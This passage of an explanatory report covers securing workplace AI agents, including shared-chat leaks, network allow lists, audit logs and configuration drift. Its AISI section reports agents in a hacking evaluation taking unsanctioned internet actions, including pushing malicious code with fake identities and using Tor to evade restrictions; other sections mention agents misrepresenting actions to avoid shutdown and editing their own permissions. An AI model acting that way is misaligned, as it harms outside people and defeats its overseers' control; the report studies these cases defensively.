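People can also expose conversations without any attacker. Chatbots often have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the link can read. In summer 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Users had chosen to share these chats and then ticked a box. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* reports that the text beside the box mentioned web searches, and suggests that some people tick boxes without reading the text. OpenAI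 withdrew the option.

Later that summer, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok in search engines, according to Daily Security Review's *Thousands of Grok AI Chats Leaked, Transcripts Indexed Publicly*. Grok's share button carried no warning that chats could become public, Fortune (2025) reports. Grok's figure is about 80 times ChatGPT's, but this is weak evidence that the warning made the difference, because the two counts came from different searches of different products. Fortune (2026) also gives a much higher figure for ChatGPT, at almost 100,000 exposed conversations.

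Shared Claude chats also appeared in Google search results in July 2026. Malwarebytes' *Shared Claude chats were searchable on Google* (2026) lists cryptocurrency wallet keys, names, addresses and work notes among the exposed material. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found that Google had also indexed items people had made with Claude, which can be documents, spreadsheets or apps. A setting that covered only chats would not have protected these items.

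Anthropic replied that users choose to make shared Claude conversations public and that nobody can guess the links (quoted in Futurism, 2026). But an unguessable link offers no protection once somebody posts it where a search engine can find it. Removing the link from search results doesn't fully reverse the exposure. Malwarebytes notes that the shared Claude links still worked after the Google problem appeared to be fixed, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found the chats on the Internet Archive.

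Disabling public links would have prevented these exposures for any company whose staff used its managed accounts. The setting disrupts staff little, because they can still share a conversation through a link that requires a company sign-in, if the product offers one. If a product can't disable public links, the company can forbid them by policy, but it can't rely on that. It is safer to keep agents that read customer data off the product.

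### AISI's cyber evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers harmful actions leaving an organisation, while the other cases involve data. In July 2026, AISI gave agents running on seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

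Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left there. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

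No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to treat it as unsolvable within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way.

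Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages don't apply to ordinary office work, because the task was hacking and the filters were off. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents used what others had left behind.

The combination rule would probably not have flagged this evaluation, because the agents had only two of Meta's three properties. They could read untrusted web pages and act on the internet, but AISI had isolated them from its other systems, so they had access to little private data.

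An allow list of outbound destinations would have prevented most of the actions. It would also have blocked the Tor anonymity network. An agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which triggered AISI's security alert. But a list of domain names might not have been enough, because GitHub is a common source of tools and also the site where the agent proposed its malicious code. An administrator can copy the approved tools to an internal server and block GitHub, or let the agent download from GitHub but not sign in or post.

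AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An organisation can guard against this by setting an expiry date for every exception to its baseline and reviewing each exception whenever the model changes. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and was able to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

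### No denominator

As with breach records, a company can't estimate its own risk from these cases, because there appears to be no public count of all the conversations people shared or of the agents that run with open internet access. AISI did count its runs, but a hacking challenge is very different from routine work such as handling a support ticket.

Researchers also tend to study popular products and publish the attacks that work, so a product with no reported leaks may be secure or may not have been examined. Severity scores don't measure how often leaks happen, only how serious a flaw would be if someone exploited it. Scorers can also disagree about severity. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

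A single reported case is enough to justify a setting that disrupts little work, such as disabling public links. It is much weaker support for a more disruptive one, such as preventing an assistant from reading any outside email. Before adopting a setting like that, a company has to estimate how much work it would lose and how bad a leak would be.

### Sharing settings for the support desk

| Setting | Value for the support desk | Check |
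|---|---|---|
| Outbound destinations | Only the model provider and the four connected services | Try an unlisted address from the host; ask each listed service to fetch one |
| Displayed content | Plain text, with no remote images | Put a test image in a draft and see whether its server receives a request |
| Sharing outside the organisation | Off by default, and off for the agent's account | Try to share a test document with an outside address |
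| Public links | Off for chats, documents and apps | Try to create one of each; open old links while signed out |
| New recipients | Refused by the agent's email tool; a worker must write separately | Ask the agent to reply to a different address |
| Data-loss check | Holds any reply that contains credentials, card numbers or another customer's details | Submit drafts containing invented examples |
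| Provider terms | No training on company data; a stated deletion date | Compare the contract with the console's settings |

Except for the data-loss check and the provider terms, these settings are fixed blocks that work whatever the model writes. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic and prefers them to probabilistic ones, which only reduce the chance of an attack. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, since attackers will look for the other 5%. A data-loss check can recognise a card number but may miss the same number when it is encoded. The check is still useful against honest mistakes that the combination rule does not cover, such as a reply that contains the wrong customer's order history.

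The approval screen should show enough for the worker to make a decision. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they learn very little from the name of a familiar service. On the support desk, the screen should show the recipient's address and any customer data in the reply.

The model provider has to be on the allow list, or the agent can't work. OpenAI notes that even when the agent client runs on a company's own machines, prompts, retrieved text and tool results may go to the provider. A firewall can't limit what happens to the data after that, so the contract should state how long the provider keeps it, whether the provider trains models on it, which of its staff and subcontractors can read it, and whether optional features have different terms. The company can check the settings in the console, but it usually has to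 rely on the provider's assurances or an outside audit to confirm deletion. The narrow lookup tool also limits what the provider receives to one customer's record per ticket, instead of the results of any query the model writes.

These settings will cause some extra work. The agent can't open a screenshot that a customer has posted on an outside website, so a support worker has to look at it. If a connected service moves to a new address, the agent will stop working until somebody updates the list. A customer who asks for a colleague to be copied on the reply will have to forward it or wait for a worker to send it.

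## Logging: what agent records must show and what organisations keep

On its first day, the support agent kept conversations for 30 days and didn't log the details of tool calls. If the attack in the stranger's PDF had worked, the log would have shown only a polite exchange about an invoice, and the company wouldn't have known which customers to warn. The tighter settings make such a theft much harder, but something can still go wrong, and an investigator will then have only the records the company chose to keep. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for those records because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, an agent can act differently even when the prompt looks the same.

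### Seven questions and one record

The table matches an investigator's questions to log fields. It uses invented values for a case in which the support agent sends a reply after a worker approves it.

| Question | Value in the record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Customer 20418, through ticket 58112 |
| Which agent and version acted? | `support-agent`, configuration 14, with the exact model version that the provider returned |
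| Under whose authority? | Credential 9f31, issued for ticket 58112; can look up customer 20418 and reply to that customer; expires 11:40 |
| What had it read? | Ticket 58112; `invoice.pdf`, with a fingerprint of the file; customer record 20418 |
| Which tool did it call, with what arguments? | `send_reply` on email server version 2.3.1; to the ticket's sender; body stored as text 77120 |
| Who approved? | Worker 117 at 10:42:15, 38 seconds after the draft appeared |
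| What changed? | The email service accepted message 88031 at 10:42:17 |

The client should write one such record for every tool call, with an ID that links all the calls made for one ticket. It should also record the calls it refused, since a refused call may be the first sign of a prompt injection. The list of what the agent had read is easy to leave out, but without it nobody could trace a bad action back to the PDF. The approval time also helps, because a worker who approved a long email after two seconds almost certainly didn't read it.

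A shared service account makes the second and third questions unanswerable. Suppose the support agent, a billing agent and a nightly reporting script all sign in to the customer database as `svc-support`, and the database logs that `svc-support` read 4,000 customer records at 10:41. Any of the three could have run the query, or an old copy of the support agent that somebody forgot to switch off. Comparing times might narrow down the source, but only if the other programs were idle. The log also can't connect the query to a particular request, because the account can read every record regardless of who made the request.

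Giving the agent its own account settles the second question but not the third. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a hijacked procurement agent, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. A credential issued for a single ticket would expose the misuse, because the log would show a request for one customer's record made with a credential issued for another customer's ticket.

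### Long traces, delegation and unseen tools

The agencies warn that agent logs are large and repetitive, and that much of their content is useless for oversight. Much of the repetition occurs because the client resends the whole history to the model at every step, and a log of each full input records it all again. If a task takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the log holds 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. The client can avoid this by storing each message once and referring to it by number afterwards.

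Delegation can obscure who made the original request. If a coordinating agent passes a refund to a billing agent, the billing agent's log may list the coordinator as the requester and leave out the customer. Each agent therefore has to pass on the original request's ID and the name of whoever delegated the task. If one agent drops the ID, the logs of every agent after it can't be linked to the original request.

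Tools may also act outside the monitored system. The client can log the call it sent and the text that came back, but not what the tool did in between. When the unofficial Postmark server began copying emails to an outside address, a client's log would have shown an ordinary message to one recipient. An investigator would have needed the email provider's log or a record of network connections. The last field in the sample record should therefore come from the service that made the change. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can compare an agent's reports with system logs.

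### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent that can edit its log can erase the evidence of an attack, either by mistake or because an outsider or insider prompted it to. The update agent that deleted firewall logs is one example. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Some program close to the agent still has to write the records. On the support desk, the client can send them to a separate machine with a credential that lets it add records but not change or delete them. An agent that can run commands on the client's machine might steal that credential and add false records, so the database and email service should also keep their own logs.

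The log machine can also make tampering detectable by chaining the records:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n − 1))

The hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before, so changing record 50 changes every fingerprint from 50 onwards. Somebody with full control of the machine could recalculate them all, so the company should copy the latest fingerprint to another system every hour. An administrator can check that the agent is unable to delete records by trying to delete a test record using the agent's account.

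### The model's explanation

Before calling a tool, many agents write a sentence or two about what they are doing and why. The agencies want organisations to log an agent's internal reasoning too. Such text is worth keeping because a mismatch between the stated plan and the tool calls can reveal a problem that the calls alone would not.

The model's written explanation for a tool call is model output, and it doesn't establish what caused the call. After reading the stranger's PDF, the model might write that it is "preparing the reconciliation the customer requested", which repeats the attacker's cover story. The agencies also warn that an agent can misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

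Rerunning the agent gives better evidence about cause. The investigator can use test accounts to run the same agent version on a copy of the ticket 20 times with the PDF and 20 times without it. If the agent tries to collect customer records in nine of the runs with the PDF and none of the runs without it, the PDF is very probably responsible. The investigator can do this only if the company has kept the inputs and knows which version ran.

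### What organisations say they can audit

An October 2026 survey by Illumio, which sells software for limiting which systems can connect to one another, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

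The 70% figure means that AI now does some things that used to need approval, not that agents generally act without supervision. Far fewer people agreed when asked about serious actions. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access.

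The two headline figures also don't show how many organisations have both problems. If everyone answered both questions, between 21% (70% plus 51%, minus 100%) and 51% of respondents had handed over decisions and couldn't audit every action.

In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, 46% couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Enterprise Management Associates conducted the survey for Cequence, the gateway vendor that helped write CIS's guides. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven percentage points. The 46% could also include organisations able to produce the trail with a week's work.

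In the same survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited each agent's access to its task. Respondents' assessments of their own logs may be just as unreliable.

News coverage can also introduce errors. SecureWorld writes that 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope and that, "of those", 29% suffered measurable impact. But the 29% and the 36% who caught a near miss add up to 65%, so both must be shares of the whole sample. Mascellino (2026) presents the 29% that way in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

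Other vendors' figures vary widely. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* cites a result from Salt Security, another security vendor, in which just 12.5% fully tracked their agents' actions. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February and found that 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). SailPoint, which sells identity software, had earlier surveyed 353 IT professionals and found that nearly half didn't fully know what their agents were accessing (TechRadar, *Love and hate*).

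Each sponsor chose its survey's questions and sells a remedy for the gap the survey found, so it has an incentive to overstate that gap. Respondents have an incentive to understate it, to make their own departments look competent, so the results could be biased in either direction. No respondent was asked to produce a log. The surveys suggest that incomplete records are probably common, but an organisation can check its own by picking an email its agent sent last month and trying to answer the seven questions about it.

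### What the main products record

Part of the problem is that records depend on the product and the subscription.

| Product | Plan | Records available | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Audit (Standard) | User, time, content accessed, plugins and agents involved | Nothing, if auditing is already on |
| Claude chats, Cowork and Claude Code | Claude Enterprise | Activity, chats, and session transcripts with tool calls | Switch on the Compliance API |
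| Claude Cowork telemetry | Team or Enterprise | Tool calls, files read or changed, manual or automatic approval | Run a system that collects it |
| An agent built on the Claude Platform | Claude Console | Account activity, without transcripts | Switch on the API and log tool calls itself |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Enterprise or Edu | Conversations, sign-ins, administrator actions, Codex use | Connect its own log system |

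Microsoft has the most convenient default, keeping Copilot's records for 180 days. A more expensive licence doesn't automatically extend that. *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot auditing, says that the E5 licence keeps email and document records for a year but Copilot interactions for the same 180 days as the cheaper E3. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by use. Its audit records also contain less than some customers expect. *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting* describes an auditor who asks for the text of prompts and responses when the firm has only the audit metadata.

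Anthropic once told customers that its audit logs and exports did not include activity in Cowork, its agent for office work, and advised against using Cowork for regulated work that needs an audit trail. It later added transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code to its Compliance API for Enterprise customers, initially as a beta (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). The beta left out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On an Enterprise plan, the account's Primary Owner has to enable the API (Anthropic), and should do so before the first agent goes live because the records may not include earlier activity.

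Of these sources, only the description of Cowork's separate telemetry mentions approvals. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says the telemetry records whether a person approved each action or the software approved it automatically.

OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers. Since December 2025, it has supplied the platform's logs as files that nobody can alter, usually within minutes (OpenAI). Fivetran's service for copying the data elsewhere can fetch only the last 30 days of several logs, according to its documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, so customers that want a longer history have to start copying early.

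None of this helps much with the support agent, because the company built it from its own client and connectors. Anthropic's *Compliance API* supplies conversation content only for Claude Enterprise. A company that builds an agent on the Claude Platform gets account activity but no conversation content, so it has to record tool calls itself.

### A common format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs produce about their own operation. Its conventions for AI give standard names to many of the fields in the sample record. One of them, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the data source and the model. It has separate fields for the model the client requested and the model that generated the response, which can differ.

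OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and result, the most useful part of the record, optional because they may contain sensitive information. With the defaults, the log could show that the support agent queried the customer database without showing whose record it requested. The tool-call fields also don't include the approver or the credential, so the company has to add both.

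The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names have also changed, and Greptime (2026) lists a release in which `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. An alert that searches for the old name would stop finding anything, with no error message. The format is still worth using because it saves translating records between products, but the company should pin the version and test its searches after each update.

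### Content, secrets and retention

A full-text log is the best evidence of what happened, but it also holds a second copy of everything sensitive that the agent has read. Customers put passwords and access keys in support tickets, as Cloudflare discovered after the Salesloft theft, and an intruder could also find them in a log that copies every ticket.

Storage cost is a weaker objection for a support desk. At 5,000 tickets a month, six steps per ticket, 2,000 tokens per step and about four characters per token, even the repetitive version of the log takes up less than a gigabyte a month. A company with thousands of coding agents would have more reason to worry about it.

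OpenTelemetry describes three choices: record no content, put it in the log itself, or store it separately and put a reference in the log. It recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because the company can then restrict access to the text without hiding the rest of the log. The support desk could use these settings:

| Data | Keep for | Access |
|---|---|---|
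| Action records, with references in place of message text | 12 months | Security team |
| Full text of prompts, tool results and drafts | 90 days | Named investigators, who must give a reason |
| Passwords, access keys and card numbers | Never; store a keyed fingerprint instead | Nobody |
| Records and text relating to an open incident | Until the investigation ends | Investigators |

The retention periods are judgements. Capital One learned of its breach about four months after the intruder copied the data. After a similar delay, these settings would have deleted the text, but the action records would still show which customers' data an agent had read. Firms in regulated industries may have to keep more.

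Redaction should happen before the client writes anything to the log, since deleting a password afterwards leaves it in backups. Replacing a card number with a keyed hash lets an investigator confirm that a particular card appeared without reading the number from the log. An attacker can break an ordinary hash by hashing every plausible card number and looking for a match, but a keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere. Redaction by pattern matching will miss some secrets, such as a password in the middle of a sentence, which is another reason to delete the full text early.

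Separate storage also lets the company delete text containing a customer's personal data on request without changing the log. The chain of fingerprints stays intact because the action record contains only a reference to that text. The customer number in the action record is still personal data, so the company needs a rule for that too.

### When somebody has to read the log

Logs can't prevent harm if nobody reads them. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix, in which detecting and responding to an incident took 15 hours on average. An agent can share a document in seconds. In the Cequence survey, 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Marsh McLennan's 2025 insurance ranking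 put logging and monitoring third among controls, but it treated them as a single item, so it doesn't show what logs achieve on their own.

Staff would soon stop checking alerts carefully if everything unusual triggered one. The support agent makes about 30,000 tool calls a month. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get about 300 false alerts a month, or ten a day. Even if the detector also catches all three real attacks that month, only about one alert in 100 is genuine.

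Alerts work better for events that should never happen:

- a call that uses one ticket's credential to request another customer's record
- an attempt to delete or change a log
- an email in the provider's log with no matching record from the client
- an hour in which tickets arrive but no records do

Changes to the agent's configuration also need alerts, which the next section covers. For the first two events, the client should suspend the agent immediately, and a person should decide whether to restart it. The agencies recommend this kind of automatic restriction when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

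Blocking an action in advance requires a mechanism other than the log. Anthropic's inference hooks, for example, send each prompt they cover to the customer's security server, which can refuse the prompt before the model reads it. The Compliance API retrieves records afterwards.

The company can test its alerts and its log together by attaching a harmless version of the stranger's PDF to a test ticket and having a test agent attempt the forbidden calls. It should measure how long the alert takes to reach a person, then ask someone who didn't plan the exercise to answer the seven questions from the records alone.

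## Drift: how agent configurations change and how to hold them to the baseline

An agent can drift from its baseline without anyone changing its settings file. The provider may replace the model, a server may add a tool, or an update may change what an existing setting does. A check that only compares the file with an approved copy will miss all of these. Researchers have repeatedly measured how public MCP servers change, and rougher figures exist for cloud systems. No published study appears to have tracked agent configurations inside organisations over time.

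### How agents drift

| Cause | Example | Does the settings file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change | An administrator widens database access to clear an urgent ticket | No, if the database stores the permission |
| "Always allow" choices | A developer stops a repeated prompt by preapproving Python | Yes, but often in a personal file |
| Vendor update | A new version changes a default | No |
| Tool added by a server | An email server starts to offer forwarding | No |
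| Unpinned package | The client loads a new release at start-up | No |
| Edited prompt or memory | An agent saves a misleading note and reads it later | No, if the prompt and memory are stored elsewhere |
| Model replacement | A general model name starts to point to a newer model | No |
| Agent edits its own settings | An agent adds a preapproval to finish a task | Yes |

Cloud administrators know the first cause well. In interviews for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), a major cloud provider described engineers who changed live systems by hand in an emergency, or tried out values in a dashboard because that was quicker than writing code. The systems drifted when nobody copied the changes back into the approved code.

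"Always allow" choices build up more gradually. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that preapproves shell commands, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% preapprove an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad preapproval could be 48% or about 24%.

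Either figure is well above the 12.6% that Kapner and colleagues found in published settings. One likely reason is that Claude Code can keep personal rules in a local file that it tells git, the version control program, to ignore (Anthropic). An administrator who compares repositories won't see those rules. The rules are also weak evidence that anyone judged the commands safe, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts when tired or short of time.

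Vendor updates can suddenly change how an agent works. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Teams whose administrator had set a default centrally saw no change. Auto mode also ignores very broad preapprovals, such as the one for Python, but leaves them in the configuration file, and they take effect again when the user leaves the mode. An unchanged file can therefore have different effects depending on the mode.

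Some drift of this kind may be an improvement. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at stake. Even so, an organisation that had made manual approval part of its baseline would have good reason to reconsider it. A baseline therefore needs a review date as well as protection against unapproved changes.

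A connector can change while its address stays the same. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP does not require a check of a server's identity or content, so an agent trusts whatever it finds at the configured address or file path. Plugins make changes harder to track because one update can affect several rows of a baseline. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes how a Claude Code plugin can bundle MCP connections, default settings and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points).

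A file comparison will detect an agent's edits to its own settings, provided that the comparison runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

### How often things change

The best measurements come from the official MCP registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, the entries for 11.9% of the servers present at the start had changed. About three quarters never changed during the period, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

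Bharti also shows how easy it is to overestimate drift. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 36%

That is three times the measured figure, because the same servers change repeatedly. A company would similarly overestimate how many of its agents had drifted if it based the estimate on the number of changes per day across them.

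In Bharti's test, rechecking only the 5% of servers ranked highest on past changes caught 26% to 29% of the known servers that changed later. It caught only 13% to 17% of all the servers that changed, because about half of those were new arrivals with no history. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each entry, rechecking a server when its fingerprint changes, and sweeping the whole catalogue periodically. A company with a few dozen connectors can check them all every day.

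A registry entry contains only a short description and some details such as a version number, so a server can add a dangerous tool without changing its entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the tools of 515 servers through 9,273 versions. It found that 32.5% of the tools in the first versions differed in the latest versions, and another 22.1% were missing. These figures measure change over each server's version history, so they don't give a monthly rate. A company that pins its servers would encounter such changes only when it updates.

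Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. New servers are also appearing quickly. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) tracks remote servers after the protocol's July 2026 revision. An earlier study had taken its first measurements about four weeks after that revision, and 581 of the 991 entries with a retrievable history first appeared after those measurements. A list of available servers made in August would have been missing more than half of these entries by the autumn.

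The evidence on agents' standing instructions comes from public code projects, which often keep these instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 of these files and found that half had never changed and 23% had changed once. In a later sample, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that 24% of files had never changed, while 31% had between 11 and 20 recorded versions. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that people now edit the files more often. Both studies count only recorded changes, so they show how often approved instructions change but don't measure unapproved changes to running agents.

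*Configuration Smells* treats the files that never changed as a defect, because work on every one of those projects had continued. A baseline can become outdated in the same way. Every agent may exactly match a baseline that describes connectors and models the company no longer uses.

For cloud systems, *Demo* (2026) cites industry data in which two thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. The figure doesn't measure how many settings drift or how serious the changes are. For agents, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) offers 18,167 configuration files with dates and numbers of changes, and *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) sets out a plan to track instruction files over time. Both rely on code repositories, so neither will show how the configuration of a support agent running on a company's own server changes.

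### The control loop

An organisation can hold its agents to a baseline by repeating six steps:

1. **Keep an inventory.** It lists each agent with its owner, model version, connectors, credentials and host.
2. **Store the approved state as code.** The settings go into a version-controlled repository, and a second person reviews every change. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this for permission rules because an organisation can then audit them and check their combined effect before deployment.
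3. **Deliver the settings centrally**, in a form that users can't override.
4. **Compare the approved state with the running one.** The program has to read live values, including each server's tool list, the database's permissions and the model version in the logs.
5. **Reset what has drifted**, automatically where that is safe.
6. **Record exceptions in the same repository**, each with an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The comparison accepts an exception until it expires and then reports it as drift.

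The expiry date matters because permissions tend to outlast the reason for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them lapse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that few of the 21 papers and open-source systems it reviewed let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, while most of the five commercial agents it examined gave users some continuing control.

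The comparison in step 4 can also be wrong. Bharti runs a scanner that stores a verdict on each server's registry description, and found that 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to text that was no longer published. About half of those had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. It now rejects copies more than 24 hours old. Another 34 apparent mismatches were false alarms that arose because two programs treated blank spaces differently before calculating the fingerprint. Checks against an agent baseline also need an age limit on the data being compared and one piece of code that calculates every fingerprint.

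The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions so that staff can return to one that worked if a change makes an agent behave unpredictably. This requires the company to save the prompt, tool versions and model version together, because restoring the settings file alone may not bring back the earlier behaviour.

### Central settings in current products

The two best-documented coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both let administrators impose settings that users can't override.

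| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What administrators can lock | Permission rules, MCP servers, bypass mode, the list of available models | Approval policies, sandbox modes, MCP servers, web search |
| When a change arrives | At start-up, then hourly from the online console or every 30 minutes from device management | At start-up, from a saved copy if that is still valid |
| If the online policy can't be fetched and there is no saved copy | Starts without it by default | Starts without it |
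| How to check | A status command names the source in use | A start-up summary shows the values |

VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool also accept central policies. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses such controls internally, including a mandatory sandbox and an approval step for unfamiliar web domains.

Users can change some settings that administrators manage centrally. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and which Codex restores at the next launch. If an administrator sets a sandbox rule as a managed default, a user can depart from the baseline until that launch. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the model an administrator sets in Claude Code is also only a default, and a user can choose another for a session unless the administrator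 restricts the list of models.

By default, Claude Code takes most settings only from the highest-ranked central source that supplies any policy. If a company has a full policy file on every laptop and later sets a single value in the online console, most of the laptop policy stops applying without warning, because the console ranks higher. The status command lists the skipped source in recent versions, and administrators can choose to merge the sources instead. Cowork runs on Claude Code but never reads the console's policy, so administrators have to check each product separately.

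Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes a fix for failed downloads, an option that prevents Claude Code from starting until it has fetched a fresh policy. With this option on, nobody can start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Device management avoids this because the policy is already on the machine. A user with administrator rights can still edit the policy, but the management software can restore it at scheduled intervals.

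The support agent's custom client can't use these controls, but the company can get much the same result by keeping the client's settings in a reviewed repository, giving the agent's account read-only access to the installed copy, and rebuilding the host from an approved image every night.

### Tests after a model or tool change

An agent whose configuration matches the baseline exactly can still behave differently. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools on 123 MCP servers in ways that imitated real updates, and gave agents the same 201 tasks before and after. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Added and modified tools caused the drop, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. Newer models may cope better, and the test measured usefulness rather than security, but it shows that a routine tool update can make an agent worse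 at its job while every setting stays the same.

Changing the model can have a large effect on security. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, with identical browser tools. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and the clients differed as well as the models, so the gap isn't purely a model effect. A company switching between these setups would still be wrong to assume that equivalent settings give equivalent protection.

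The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to evaluate agents under changes in tools, models and access. For the support desk, that means two sorts of test. Fixed blocks, such as the database's refusal to return another customer's record, need only one attempt at each forbidden action after a change to a connector or credential. Behaviour that depends on the model needs repeated runs:

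- Replay 100 old tickets and compare the drafts with those of the previous version.
- Repeat the test with the harmless PDF and count how often the agent attempts a forbidden call.
- Submit tickets that the agent should pass to a person, and see whether it does.

The number of runs limits what the company can conclude. Sixty independent runs without a failure make a failure rate above 5% unlikely (0.95^60 is about 4.6%), but ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 failure-free runs.

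The company should keep the old version running until the new one passes. Testing has to start well before the provider withdraws the old model, because the company can't keep using it after that. An alert should also go off when the model version in a log record differs from the approved one, in case the provider changes which model a general name refers to.

### How many deviations stay open

A simple formula, known as Little's law, shows how much faster checking helps:

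average number open = arrival rate × average time open

Suppose a company has 200 agents, and each undergoes 0.5 unapproved changes a month. That makes 100 new deviations a month. With monthly checks, a deviation can begin at any point between two checks, so it waits 15 days on average before anyone finds it. If the fix then takes ten days, the average deviation stays open for 25 days:

100 × 25/30 = 83 open on average

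With daily checks, the average wait is 12 hours. A reset within an hour brings the total to at most 13 hours, and a month has 720:

100 × 13/720 = 1.8, or about 2 open on average

| Checks | Time to fix | Average time open | Open on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Ten days | 25 days | 83 |
| Monthly | One hour | 15 days | 50 |
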